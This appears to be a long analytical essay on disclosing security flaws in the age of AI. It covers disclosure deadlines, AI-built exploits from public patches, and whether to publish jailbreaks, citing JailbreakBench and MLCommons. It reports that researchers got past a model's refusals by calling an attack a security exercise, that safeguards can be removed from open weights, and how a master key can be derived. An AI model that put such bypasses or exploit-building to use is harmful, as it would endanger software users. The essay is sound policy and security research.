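Both studies describe trends without a comparison group, so neither can show what AI or publication caused. Conditions may also have changed since June, when VulnCheck's data end. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, writes that the cyber risks of AI began to materialise with a wave of critical disclosures in late October.

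### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large US companies early access to Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in their own and open-source software. Mosk used the launch as a natural experiment. He compared, over the six months before and after it, 13 participating organisations with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's rules barred from using its models.

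The participants' published flaws rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more per organisation each month. The two groups had followed similar trends before the launch, and there was no effect when the analysis used a false launch date a year earlier. This is fairly good evidence that access to the model caused an increase, although Anthropic chose the participants and the Chinese firms are much smaller on average. The rise was only about 40% relative to 26 large firms outside China, measured over a shorter period.

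The extra publications had little visible effect on attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the participants' flaws within a month of publication, and this share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. Much of the fall was probably due to the larger number of published flaws, because the number of exploited flaws did not change compared with the 26 large firms. Both before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the participants' newly published flaws each month within three months of publication.

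A fall in the share of published flaws that attackers exploit could make publication look protective when it isn't. Suppose attackers exploit 5 of a company's 100 published flaws. If the company then publishes another 100 that no attacker wants, the share falls from 5% to 2.5%, but its customers suffer just as many attacks. Mosk calls the decline suggestive because the small numbers of treated firms and exploited flaws make the estimates uncertain. His counts rule out a doubling of exploited flaws but not a moderate rise or fall.

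The number of participants' flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with publications, while the number of exploited flaws stayed flat. One explanation is that attackers have limited time and choose the flaws most useful to them. If so, publishing one more ordinary flaw may add little harm, but publishing an exceptionally useful one could still add a lot. Cheap automation could also remove the limit on attackers' time.

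Mosk's study is the closest to an experiment, but it tests the effect of giving companies an AI model, not of publication. Most of the flaws also became public together with a fix. The results are therefore encouraging for coordinated disclosure, but they provide little evidence about publishing unfixed flaws.

He also checked whether repairs had slowed. Among flaws reported through one large disclosure programme, the participants were no slower to release fixes than before, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to users. But these figures cover only flaws that makers had fixed and disclosed, so they would not show a backlog among unpublished ones. Anthropic says its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, and most were still unpublished when it reported this.

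### From a public fix to a working exploit

A released fix protects users only after they install it. The time between release and installation is called the patch gap. Open-source projects often add a fix to their public code some time before they release it, and some researchers use "patch gap" for that earlier period instead. During that period, attackers can read the fix but ordinary users can't install it.

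*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of this earlier period. The researchers gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the information that was public when each of six Firefox versions came out between 17 September and 26 October. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer.

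It succeeded against all six versions, using about $1,000 of computing for each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. The previous section's illustration was therefore realistic in allowing two days for building an exploit, and may even have given defenders too much time.

Setting up and testing the Firefox attacks cost more than $100,000, though an attacker could reuse that work. A similar effort against Chrome failed. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, so the public fix alone was not enough to build them. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and a patch came out on 27 October.

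The experiment shows that an attacker with modest resources could build such exploits, but not that anyone has used them. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall. They recommend that makers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, then release them quickly. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but a fix that just misses one release could still be public for days before the next.

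Closed models reached similar abilities earlier. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's own tests in June. An N-day is a publicly known flaw that some users haven't patched. According to SecurityWeek, Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight Windows flaws, all within 18 hours. Windows updates typically take seven days to reach 90% of a company's managed devices, and the forced restart comes on day 11. An attacker would need to do further work to turn the exploits into a real campaign, but would have several days to do it.

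Restricting access to the strongest models only delays attackers from getting similar ones. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM 5.3 at the level the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. After that delay, anyone with enough computing power can run a model of similar skill and remove its safeguards. Removing them may not be necessary, since Ament and colleagues met no refusals when they described the attack to the model as a security exercise.

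Many organisations are patching more slowly. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a security company's summary of Verizon's annual report on data breaches, says the median time to patch grew by 11 days in a year. Lbath and colleagues cite earlier research in which a patch for ordinary office software could take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. Mosk's finding that makers are keeping up is compatible with both figures because he measured the release of fixes, not their installation.

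The third premise therefore holds much better for some users than for others, a difference that an average across all users would hide. Someone whose browser updates itself may be safe within days, while a hospital that has to test each patch on old equipment could be exposed for months. Mitra and Ransbotham warn that poorer and less sophisticated users may suffer more of the harm from disclosure.

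### Repairs that stop only the known attack

Even an installed patch may not remove the weakness. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems could attack and repair the same software. The five test environments had no published solutions, and some included real flaws that the makers had not yet patched, so the models were less likely than those in *HoF-Bench* to have seen the answers in training.

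Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. In the environment with the largest gap, the systems averaged 0.60 out of 1 for attack and 0.08 for repair. The tasks had different marking schemes, so the scores don't directly measure whether attackers or defenders would win. The researchers also chose software in their own areas of expertise, and five examples can't represent software in general.

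A second comparison used 209 flaws that were already public. The older GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 161 and repaired 175, while the newer GPT-5.5 exploited 201 but repaired only 178. A repair counted as successful if it stopped the observed crash, so some of the repaired flaws may still be exploitable in other ways.

Heldt and colleagues checked for this in a separate experiment, in which AI attackers and defenders took turns. The attacker could read each repair and look for a way around it. Another exploit worked in 92 (about 18%) of the 524 tests where the original exploit no longer did. Some of these tests ran while defenders were still working, and many came from the same sessions, so the figure is not a failure rate for finished patches. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of real software in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely.

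All of these were laboratory exploits, and the experiment does not measure how many victims an attacker would reach. It still matters to anyone who plans to publish an attack after a patch is released, because the published method could show readers where to look for a variant that the patch missed. If the shop wants to publish an attack on its refund assistant, it should first have testers try new variants against the repair.

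## Disclosure deadlines and partial release

The shop's red team can show its attack to the payments engineer, and the head of customer operations can order a repair, but an outsider who finds a flaw in another company's software has no authority to order one. Outsiders usually follow a procedure called coordinated disclosure. Most arguments about it are over how long the finder should wait before publishing and how much detail to give.

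### From private report to publication

The procedure has six steps:

1. The finder sends the maker a private report that describes the flaw, shows how to reproduce it and gives a date for publication.
2. The maker acknowledges the report and works out whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. If nobody answers, the finder can ask an outside coordinator such as CERT to try.
3. The maker writes and tests a repair, and the finder may check it.
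4. Until the repair is ready, both sides observe an embargo. They may let in other companies whose products contain the same code.
5. The deadline arrives. If there is still no repair, the finder has to publish anyway or grant more time.
6. The finder publishes the details, sometimes after a further wait so that users can install the repair.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives one set of disclosure rules. From January 2027, Anthropic will aim to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days without an answer. It may give 14 extra days to a maker who is making progress, and cuts the deadline to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

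People report many flaws publicly without first reporting them privately. In *Towards More Effective Responsible Disclosure for Vulnerability Research*, Bai and Wu checked 100 recent Linux flaws and found that all of them had been reported publicly before they were repaired. This is partly because Linux developers often post a proposed repair to a public mailing list, which attackers can also read, before a maintainer accepts it.

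### What a deadline changes

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, did much to make a 90-day disclosure deadline normal. For more than a decade before that, its researchers had let software makers choose the disclosure date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019).

A deadline makes delay harmful to the maker as well as to its users. Suppose that repairing a flaw within 90 days would cost a company an extra $50,000, and that it would lose $400,000 if the flaw became public unrepaired. The company should hurry if it thinks the chance that the finder will publish is more than one in eight. The deadline has no effect if the company expects the finder to hold off.

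By July 2025 Project Zero had extended its deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. Anthropic has been less strict. About three weeks after it opened a public dashboard of its findings, VulnCheck pointed out that ten findings were past the 90-day deadline and still unpublished. In November 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it had overdue reports of serious flaws, and gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets no deadline by default, though OpenAI reserves the right to publish. Trail of Bits, a security company, publishes unfixed flaws after 90 days if the maker hasn't tried to propose another date, so a maker can delay publication by proposing one.

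The early evidence that deadlines work was weaker than it looked. Google (2015) reported that makers had repaired 85% of 154 flaws within 90 days, and 95% of the 73 flaws that were both reported and repaired after 1 October 2014. But Google published those figures in February 2015, so a flaw reported in December could be among the 73 only if its maker had repaired it in less than 90 days.

Later figures are better. From February 2015 to July 2025, makers repaired 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (85%) within 90 days. They repaired another 238 during a 14-day grace period, which Project Zero allowed if a repair was nearly ready, and missed both deadlines for the remaining 60. Of the 298 flaws still open on day 90, makers repaired 80% in the next two weeks. At the average pace of the first 90 days, they would have repaired about a quarter. Some of those repairs were probably waiting for a scheduled monthly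 update, but the jump suggests that many makers timed their work to meet the final deadline. The figures can't show how much slower the same makers would have been without a deadline, or which other repairs they put off.

When the deadline passed without a fix, Project Zero published the details, including code that demonstrates the flaw. It argued that this did little harm because an attacker usually needs to combine several flaws, and anyone able to supply the others could probably have managed without the one it had published. That argument was reasonable in 2019, but it is weaker now that an AI model can do much of the remaining work for about $1,000, as Epoch AI's Firefox test showed.

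On 9 November 2026 a researcher, Sean Bales, published what he said were 33 flaws in N-central, software that companies use to manage computers remotely, and code to demonstrate them, without first reporting them privately. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *N-able Rushes Out N-central Fixes After 33 Zero-Days Go Public*, the maker, N-able, took its hosted service offline the same day and released an emergency repair the next. The repair covered seven officially numbered flaws and switched off the remote-control feature, with more repairs to follow. Attackers had already tried overnight to break into decoy systems set up by a security company.

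Bales argued that publication forces makers to act as fast as possible, and N-able acted very fast. The company's chief executive replied that publishing exploit code early gives attackers a head start. Because Bales had never contacted the company, nobody knows whether a private report with a 30-day deadline would have led to the same repairs without an emergency.

### The changes of November 2026

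On 13 November 2026 Project Zero announced that it would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a repair exists. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that the period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The policy no longer includes a grace period. If makers repaired flaws no faster than before, about 15% of flaws would become public unrepaired under a 90-day limit, up from 3%. However, makers who used to aim for day 104 may now aim for day 90.

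Silvanovich gives three reasons, all involving language models. Attackers find flaws faster, and are more likely to find one that is under embargo. They can also work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate with software makers over whether each flaw counts as repaired.

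Three days later, Anthropic shortened its own deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for the rest. The new deadlines apply to flaws it reports on or after 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also gives rediscovery as a reason, and adds that models can now help write fixes. Anthropic says it sees more rediscovery than before but gives no figures.

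Google's bounty programme for its own products is changing too. Under Google's *Expanding Transparency*, it will automatically publish reports that are submitted from 1 December 2026 and earn $10,000 or more. Publication will come at least 30 days after the repair, and researchers can stay anonymous and suggest edits. Google hopes the reports will teach people and AI agents to find better bugs, a version of the argument that published attacks help everyone build better defences. Because Google publishes only after the repair, the change puts no new pressure on it to repair bugs faster.

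Project Zero and Anthropic have very different policies for the period after a patch. The table shows how many days after the private report full details become public, ignoring extensions. "90+30" is the rule Project Zero used from 2021 to 2026, when it waited 30 days after a patch.

| Patch released | 90+30 | Project Zero now | Project Zero from 2028 | Anthropic from 2027, serious flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
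| Day 10 | Day 40 | Day 90 | Day 30 | Day 40 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Never | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 30 | Day 30 |

For a maker who patches within 60 days, Project Zero's current rule delays publication compared with the old one. This is hard to reconcile with Silvanovich's view that waiting after a patch is pointless and gives users a false sense of secrecy. A maker can ask for earlier publication, and the inconsistency will mostly disappear when the limit falls to 30 days. The rule also has a precedent. Willis (2021) describes a 2020 trial in which Project Zero published after 90 days regardless of the repair, but with a grace period. Project Zero added the 30-day wait in 2021 to give users time to install patches.

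Anthropic will still wait after a patch, but for 30 days instead of 45. Its policy and Project Zero's rest on different assumptions about attackers. Waiting protects users who are slow to install the patch if many attackers depend on someone else's write-up. If all attackers can build an exploit from the patch, waiting only keeps information from defenders. Silvanovich calls this last assumption "reasonable, though imperfect", and it probably holds best for skilled attackers and popular software.

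The wait matters most when a repair has to pass through several companies. Willis (2025) describes an "upstream patch gap", in which, for example, the maker of a chip driver has a repair ready but the phone makers that use the driver haven't added it to their products. Until they do, the owners of those phones can't install it.

The two policies also differ on severity. Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline, because a flaw's severity doesn't change how likely attackers are to find it. The earlier illustration in days of exposure supports this. If a flaw does ten times as much damage per day, secrecy and publication both become ten times as harmful, so the better choice stays the same. But severity does matter to a maintainer who can't repair everything at once, and Anthropic's two deadlines help that maintainer decide what to fix first. Project Zero needs this less, since it reports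 only flaws of substantial severity. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's own rating, so a maintainer can get 15 more days by rating a serious flaw as moderate.

### What makers and maintainers object to

Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. They warned that an immediate change would expose users to unpatched flaws while companies were still learning to work faster. They also expected that under a strict deadline, companies would handle Project Zero's reports before more serious ones from other people, and that some would give up on a deadline they couldn't meet.

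Project Zero responded by phasing in the limits, a partial concession on all three points. It has also acknowledged that some makers already put its reports ahead of others. It answered in 2019 that more researchers should set deadlines, so that makers would have to rank flaws by their impact. That would work if makers had enough staff to meet every deadline. Makers without enough staff will miss some, and each missed deadline gives attackers a working description of an unrepaired flaw.

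Volunteers maintain much of this software, and many are overloaded. OpenSSL received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now gets as many as 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Only about one report in ten over the past year led to a published vulnerability, but someone had to investigate the others too. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says each report to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, takes hours to days to assess. If OpenSSL's reports took between half a day and two days each, 70 a month would occupy roughly two to seven full-time engineers.

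Curl stopped accepting security reports for part of the summer so its maintainers could rest, and resumed on 3 August, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*. In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, burnout was the main worry about AI-assisted work on large projects, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026). The security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up" under the new deadlines.

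Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had taken less than 30 days to fix each flaw Project Zero reported to them in 2026, except for one that took 31. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes both. Her reply is good evidence that volunteers can meet the deadline when they get a few careful reports. It doesn't show what they neglected in the meantime, and she didn't say how many flaws she was counting.

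Anthropic's experience looks very different. Anthropic (2026) says on its dashboard that by 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, which had patched 629. Outside security firms had checked 1,862 of the reports before they were sent. Even if all the patches were for checked flaws, about two thirds of the checked flaws remained unrepaired. Many reports may have been recent, so their deadlines may not have passed. But unless projects patch faster, 30-day deadlines could make many unrepaired flaws public. Anthropic promises to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many findings, and to include a proposed patch where it can. It also exempts from its deadlines any findings that no human has reviewed.

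Better reports would help more than longer deadlines if Stenberg is right that the repair is usually quick once someone has confirmed the flaw. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft used an AI system to search six open-source projects. According to Centrum.cz, the system flagged 9,791 possible problems, automated sorting and human checks reduced these to 99 private reports, each with a suggested repair, and the projects had fixed 55 by 15 November. The raw output would have given the projects about 100 times as many items to read.

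In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) goes further and argues that maintainers should put their effort into sorting and fixing flaws. When he led security for the programming language Go, he taught new colleagues that they owed prompt answers to anyone who reported a flaw privately, because the reporter was offering insight and secrecy. He thinks both are worth much less now that maintainers and attackers can run the same models. If he is right, a finder's deadline matters less too, because the maintainer has to assume that attackers will find the flaw before the deadline.

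### Publishing part of an attack

A finder can release some information about a flaw without publishing full details, and the smallest useful release is the fact that the flaw exists. In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing the maker, the product and the deadline's expiry date within about a week of each report. Willis hoped that companies further down the supply chain would then ask the maker for the repair. He expected no benefit to attackers, since everyone knows that complex software has flaws. Even Schneier, a champion of full disclosure, wrote in Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) that he had mixed feelings about the change.

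AI makes small hints more valuable to attackers. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues into working exploits, which makes embargoes less effective. The name of one component is a much stronger clue than the name of a large product, because an attacker can run a cheap model on that component repeatedly, knowing that there is something to find.

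Anthropic's dashboard reveals less at first. It publishes a hash for each finding, as a red team can do for its plan. Once Anthropic has told the maintainer, it adds the severity and the date of discovery. It reveals the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends. The hash doesn't help an attacker, but outsiders can count the findings and see how old they are.

A finder can also describe a flaw and withhold the exploit code. This delays attackers if the exploit is hard to build, so the delay shrinks as AI models get better at writing exploits. It also means defenders can't use the code to test their own systems. Project Zero publishes code that demonstrates the flaw but usually isn't a complete attack, so that defenders can check a repair while attackers still have work to do.

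California divided its findings another way in 2007, when its secretary of state, Debra Bowen, commissioned the University of California to review voting machines from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Some teams attacked the machines and others read the source code. Their public reports described the kinds of weakness they found and what an attacker could do with them. They put the details needed to carry out the attacks in confidential annexes.

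The division worked because the public and the state needed different things. Voters and county officials wanted to know whether to trust the machines, and they could decide that without instructions for breaking them. In August Bowen withdrew approval of all three makers' systems and approved them again with conditions, including tight limits on the number of Diebold and Sequoia touch-screen machines. Makers and election officials complained that the testers had access to source code and equipment that no real attacker would get. Readers could weigh that complaint because the public reports described the testers' access. They couldn't check the attacks, so they had to rely on the university's teams to say whether each one worked.

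### When the repair takes years

In 2003, Matt Blaze, who later led the team that read Sequoia's source code, faced a harder case at AT&T Labs. He showed how someone with an ordinary key to one door in a building could make the master key that opens every door.

In the usual kind of lock, each cut in the key lifts a stack of pins to a certain height. A master-keyed lock accepts two heights at each position, one for the door's own key and one for the master key. But it checks each position separately, so it also opens for a key that mixes the two. An attacker with a key to one door copies it except at the first position, which they leave uncut. They try the copy in the lock, file that position slightly deeper and try again. If the lock opens at a depth different from their own key's, they have found the master key's first cut. They then do the same at the next position with a new blank.

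With *P* positions and *D* possible depths, this takes at most *P* × (*D* − 1) tries. A lock with five positions and ten depths has 100,000 possible keys, but the attacker needs no more than 45 tries and a few blank keys.

Blaze couldn't have published a harmless summary and kept the details confidential, because anyone who hears that the master key can be found one position at a time already has most of the attack. No one could send out a patch either, since the fix was to replace the building's locks, or at least take the most sensitive doors off the master system. Locksmiths criticised him for endangering the public, although some also said that their trade had known of the trick for years. If so, secrecy had mostly kept it from the building owners who relied on the locks. Publication let them decide which doors needed better protection, but it also exposed the method to tenants and employees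 who had never thought of it. Nobody counted how many owners added protection or how many tenants and employees used the method.

Processors are also hard to replace, but Project Zero gave the makers of chips affected by Spectre and Meltdown 216 days instead of its usual 90. Both weaknesses let one program read another's data. Chip makers and operating-system developers used the embargo to prepare software that reduced the danger. They had planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but outsiders noticed unusual changes in the public Linux code and began to work out why, so Project Zero and others published on 3 January. According to TechSpot, critics objected that full patches were not yet widespread.

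Both new policies allow for such cases. Silvanovich says Project Zero will still make rare exceptions, and Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. Silvanovich also urges makers to prepare defences other than a patch, such as switching off remote control, as N-able did.

Extra time helps only if the people who have to make the repair know about the flaw. A few companies could do most of the repair work for Spectre and Meltdown in secret, but repairing the locks Blaze studied fell to thousands of building owners, and telling all of them would have been much the same as publishing.

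## Publishing attacks on AI models

The usual advice on publishing software flaws is to give the maker time to release a patch first, which assumes that the maker will release one. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019) that people in AI had borrowed this advice too readily. OpenAI had withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating program, for much of 2019 for fear of misuse, and some opponents of that decision had used arguments from software security.

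In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, a publication helps attackers less if they would have got the knowledge anyway, and helps defenders more if an effective countermeasure exists and is easy to spread. Software flaws usually meet both conditions for helping defenders, because the maker can correct the code. But someone who uses a text generator to write convincing lies exploits readers' trust, and a software update can't fix that. Publication may therefore favour attackers more in AI than in software.

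Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about the misuse of AI research in general. An attack on an AI model is a slightly different case, because the developer can at least change the model. Whether that is enough depends on who runs the model and how much of the weakness the change removes.

### Where AI models differ from software

A hosted model runs on its developer's own servers, so the developer can change it for every user at once. Users don't have to install anything, so there is no patch gap. This is the best reply to the argument in Shevlane and Dafoe's paper, which they wrote before OpenAI began offering hosted language models in 2020.

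Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. But Google doesn't want a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because, it says, fixing them requires "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Both could be right, since a developer might block one method in days and still need years to fix the weakness behind it.

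If the developer can block each variant of an attack but cannot remove the weakness, there is no single period of exposure that ends with a repair. Suppose that attackers take an average of *a* days to find a new variant after the developer blocks the last one, and that the developer takes *b* days to block it. A working attack then exists for this share of the time:

*b* / (*a* + *b*)

The numbers in this table are invented.

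| | *a* | *b* | Share of time with a working attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method stays private | 30 days | 3 days | 9% |
| Published, and the developer is no faster | 3 days | 3 days | 50% |
| Published, and the developer is faster | 3 days | 1 day | 25% |
| Published, and defenders learn to make variants hard to find | 30 days | 1 day | 3% |

Even if publicity makes the developer three times as fast, users are worse off than under secrecy. For users to be no worse off, the developer would have to block each variant within about seven hours. Publication helps users only in the last row, where defenders learn something general from the attack. But if attackers already know the method, they will find variants in three days whether or not anyone publishes it, so publication does not make users worse off.

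An attack may also work on models from several developers. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) tested attack strings that a program had written for Vicuna, an open-weight model, on two of OpenAI's models. The strings worked for 80% of harmful requests on Vicuna, 47% on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4. A finder therefore can't assume that an attack will or won't work on other models. If the finder tells only one developer and publishes after that developer has fixed its model, users of other models may be exposed.

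The Claude Fable 5 case shows the risk of treating a shared behaviour as one company's flaw. The US government acted against Fable 5 after a report from Amazon, but Resilient Cyber's *Newsletter 104* says Amazon's tests found the same behaviour in every frontier model the company tried, including GPT-5.5 and its own. If so, the shutdown removed only one of several models that could do the same thing. That finding would also be consistent with the objection that the prompts were ordinary requests to find and fix bugs.

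Released weights are the hardest case for a defender because nobody can recall them. But a published jailbreak adds little for an attacker who has downloaded the model, since they can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The jailbreak is more useful to someone who has only a chat window. If the online shop runs its refund assistant on a downloaded model, a cheat can't retrain the shop's copy but can paste in a published prompt. The model's developer may release a better version, but the patch gap returns because every shop then has to install it.

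### The case for sharing attacks

JailbreakBench is both a benchmark and a public library of attacks. For each attack, it stores the prompts, the model's responses, the judge's verdicts and the settings. It also has a list of 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic to detect models that refuse too much.

Chao and colleagues built JailbreakBench because researchers often couldn't repeat each other's work. Many had withheld their prompts, and others had used private code or commercial models that kept changing. The benchmark tests each attack on the same requests and scores it with the same judge. GCG did worse than earlier papers had reported, which Chao and colleagues attribute mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. Other researchers can check that explanation by running the stored prompts. Within two months of the preliminary release, several groups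 were using parts of the benchmark, including Google's Gemini 1.5 team.

Before publishing, Chao and colleagues shared the attacks and results with leading AI companies. They also gave three reasons for thinking that publication would do more good than harm:

- Attackers can already produce such prompts, because the code for most jailbreaks is public.
- Most of the information that the prompts extract is available through search engines.
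- Developers can train models on the prompts to make them more resistant.

The first reason is fair for a skilled attacker, but someone who can't run the code still gains from a library of finished prompts. The second was stronger in 2024, when models had less knowledge. It also applies only to the 100 requests in the benchmark, and some attacks use a template that a reader could reuse with a more dangerous request.

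Shared prompts are also an easy test for a defence to pass. One filter cut the success rate of the strongest attack on GPT-4 from 78% to 10%, but the researchers had reused prompts written for the unfiltered model. Chao and colleagues say an attack designed for the filter might succeed more often, so 10% is a minimum success rate.

### Whether published attacks lead to better defences

The third reason matters most for weaknesses that have no complete patch. Chao and colleagues present it as an expectation, and their own results show why it needs testing. A popular jailbreak template published in 2023 worked for 90% of requests to Vicuna but for none to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They think OpenAI had probably blocked it because it was so well known. Yet a newer attack succeeded on 93% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 78% to GPT-4, so any block OpenAI added for the template gave little protection against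 the newer attack.

There are signs of wider improvement. The UK AI Security Institute researcher who gave the *State of Jailbreaks* talk said his team broke one model in about ten minutes with a public attack the team already knew. A model released six months later took more than seven hours. The second model's developer may have trained it on public attacks, but may also have added filters or hired better testers. In Nasr and colleagues' study, the defence trained on known attacks failed 96% of the time against attackers who adapted to it.

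Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more hopeful, saying that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. That would help a great deal against further attacks from a known class, but much less against other attacks.

Altogether, this is weak support for the claim that training on published attacks protects models against new kinds of attack. A direct test would need three copies of one model. The developer would leave the first unchanged, train the second on published attacks, and train the third on the same number of attacks made by its own staff. Testers would then attack all three with methods invented later. Suppose these attacks succeed 40% of the time on the first copy, 25% on the second and 27% on the third. Training on attacks would have lowered the success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, but using published attacks instead of the staff's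 own would account for only two of those points. A small developer without a red team would gain more from publication, because its realistic alternative is not training on attacks at all.

Published attacks can improve defences only if someone develops those defences, and Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that academic careers reward attack research more. An attack paper needs to show only one failure, perhaps of one model under favourable conditions. Reviewers expect a defence to hold across many models and against attackers who adapt, without making the system slower or less useful. Each new model also gives attack researchers something new to write about, while a defence can lose its value as soon as someone breaks it.

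Zhang counted the attack and defence papers cited in 16 reviews of research on AI security and privacy. After removing duplicates, Zhang found 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attack papers for each defence paper. The imbalance was larger at security conferences and journals (189 to 90) than at AI ones (332 to 297).

The ratio of attack to defence papers depends heavily on which reviews are in the sample. Zhang's figures, including duplicates, add up to 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.40. Dropping the most attack-heavy review, which cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers, lowers the ratio to 1.10. Dropping the review that cites the most defence papers (162, against 19 attack papers) raises it to 1.92. The ratios in four surveys of language models range from 0.81 to 5.13, so the evidence about jailbreaks is mixed.

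One reasonable objection is that researchers have to find out how systems fail before they can defend them. Zhang replies that the gap should have narrowed as the field matured, but it widened between 2017 and 2022. That reply is weak if it rests on yearly counts, because the gap between two growing numbers widens even when their ratio stays the same. Another objection is that good defences already exist, but companies either struggle to implement them or use them without publishing anything. Zhang largely accepts this, and wants more credit for engineering and deployment as well as for defence papers. Zhang doesn't say how to change the incentives, but conferences could give more weight to attack papers that also test a repair.

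### What MLCommons withheld

MLCommons, a consortium that builds shared AI benchmarks, chose much tighter controls than JailbreakBench. Its benchmark tests how far known jailbreaks weaken a model's safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight open-weight systems gave unsafe responses to 11.08% of plain harmful requests and to 18.65% of the same requests when jailbreaks were applied.

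They decided separately what to do with each kind of material:

| Material | Published | Kept for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Broad categories | Which attacks they used, the finished prompts and the code |
| Judging | Marking scheme, rules and measured error rates | The judge models, their instructions and thresholds |
| Results for each system | Overall grade and loss of safety under attack | Results by type of harm and type of attack |
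| Results for all systems together | By type of harm and by type of attack | Individual prompts and responses |

Maple and colleagues ask whether a release only documents a weakness or also reduces the effort, skill or resources needed to exploit it. They treat publication as irreversible and consider the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one. That rule alone could justify withholding almost anything, so they also consider whether the content has a lawful use, how capable the likely attackers are, and whether those attackers lack information or materials, since instructions matter less if attackers cannot get the materials.

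The other reason for secrecy is that developers could overfit to the benchmark by training their models on public prompts or tuning them to satisfy a public judge. This is the stronger reason here, because MLCommons took all its attacks from papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions rather than inventing new ones.

Some results are restricted for reasons other than danger. For now, Maple and colleagues withhold each system's results by type of harm because the judge makes too many errors and they can't yet give proper margins of error. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that each system's results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to it, and Maple and colleagues expect to publish those results in a later version. For weapons that could kill large numbers of people, they expect to only ever publish combined results for all the systems.

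The controls make some of the findings hard to interpret. Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. They may be robust, but they may also have failed to understand the altered prompts or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, or the judge may have been wrong. An outsider could read the prompts and responses in JailbreakBench and form an opinion, but only an authorised reviewer can do this for the MLCommons benchmark. Maple and colleagues mention only one review of the attack code, by a member of the consortium. A review by someone outside the consortium is more important because several of the paper's authors work for companies that make AI models.

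MLCommons publishes only part of its ordinary safety benchmark, dividing more than 24,000 prompts per language between a public practice set and a private test set. Dividing jailbreaks the same way would let outsiders see what the test is like without revealing the prompts used for scoring. The public set could consist of old attacks that most developers have already blocked.

### Two release decisions

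Researchers who find a new way past a company's safeguards have to decide what to publish and whom to tell first. When the UK AI Security Institute beat Constitutional Classifiers with an automated search, it told both affected companies at least six weeks before publication, and both reproduced the attack with its help, according to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026). The paper leaves out the code, the attack strings and much of the method's detail. The institute published the paper so that defenders elsewhere, including people who don't work on jailbreaks, would know about this class of attack.

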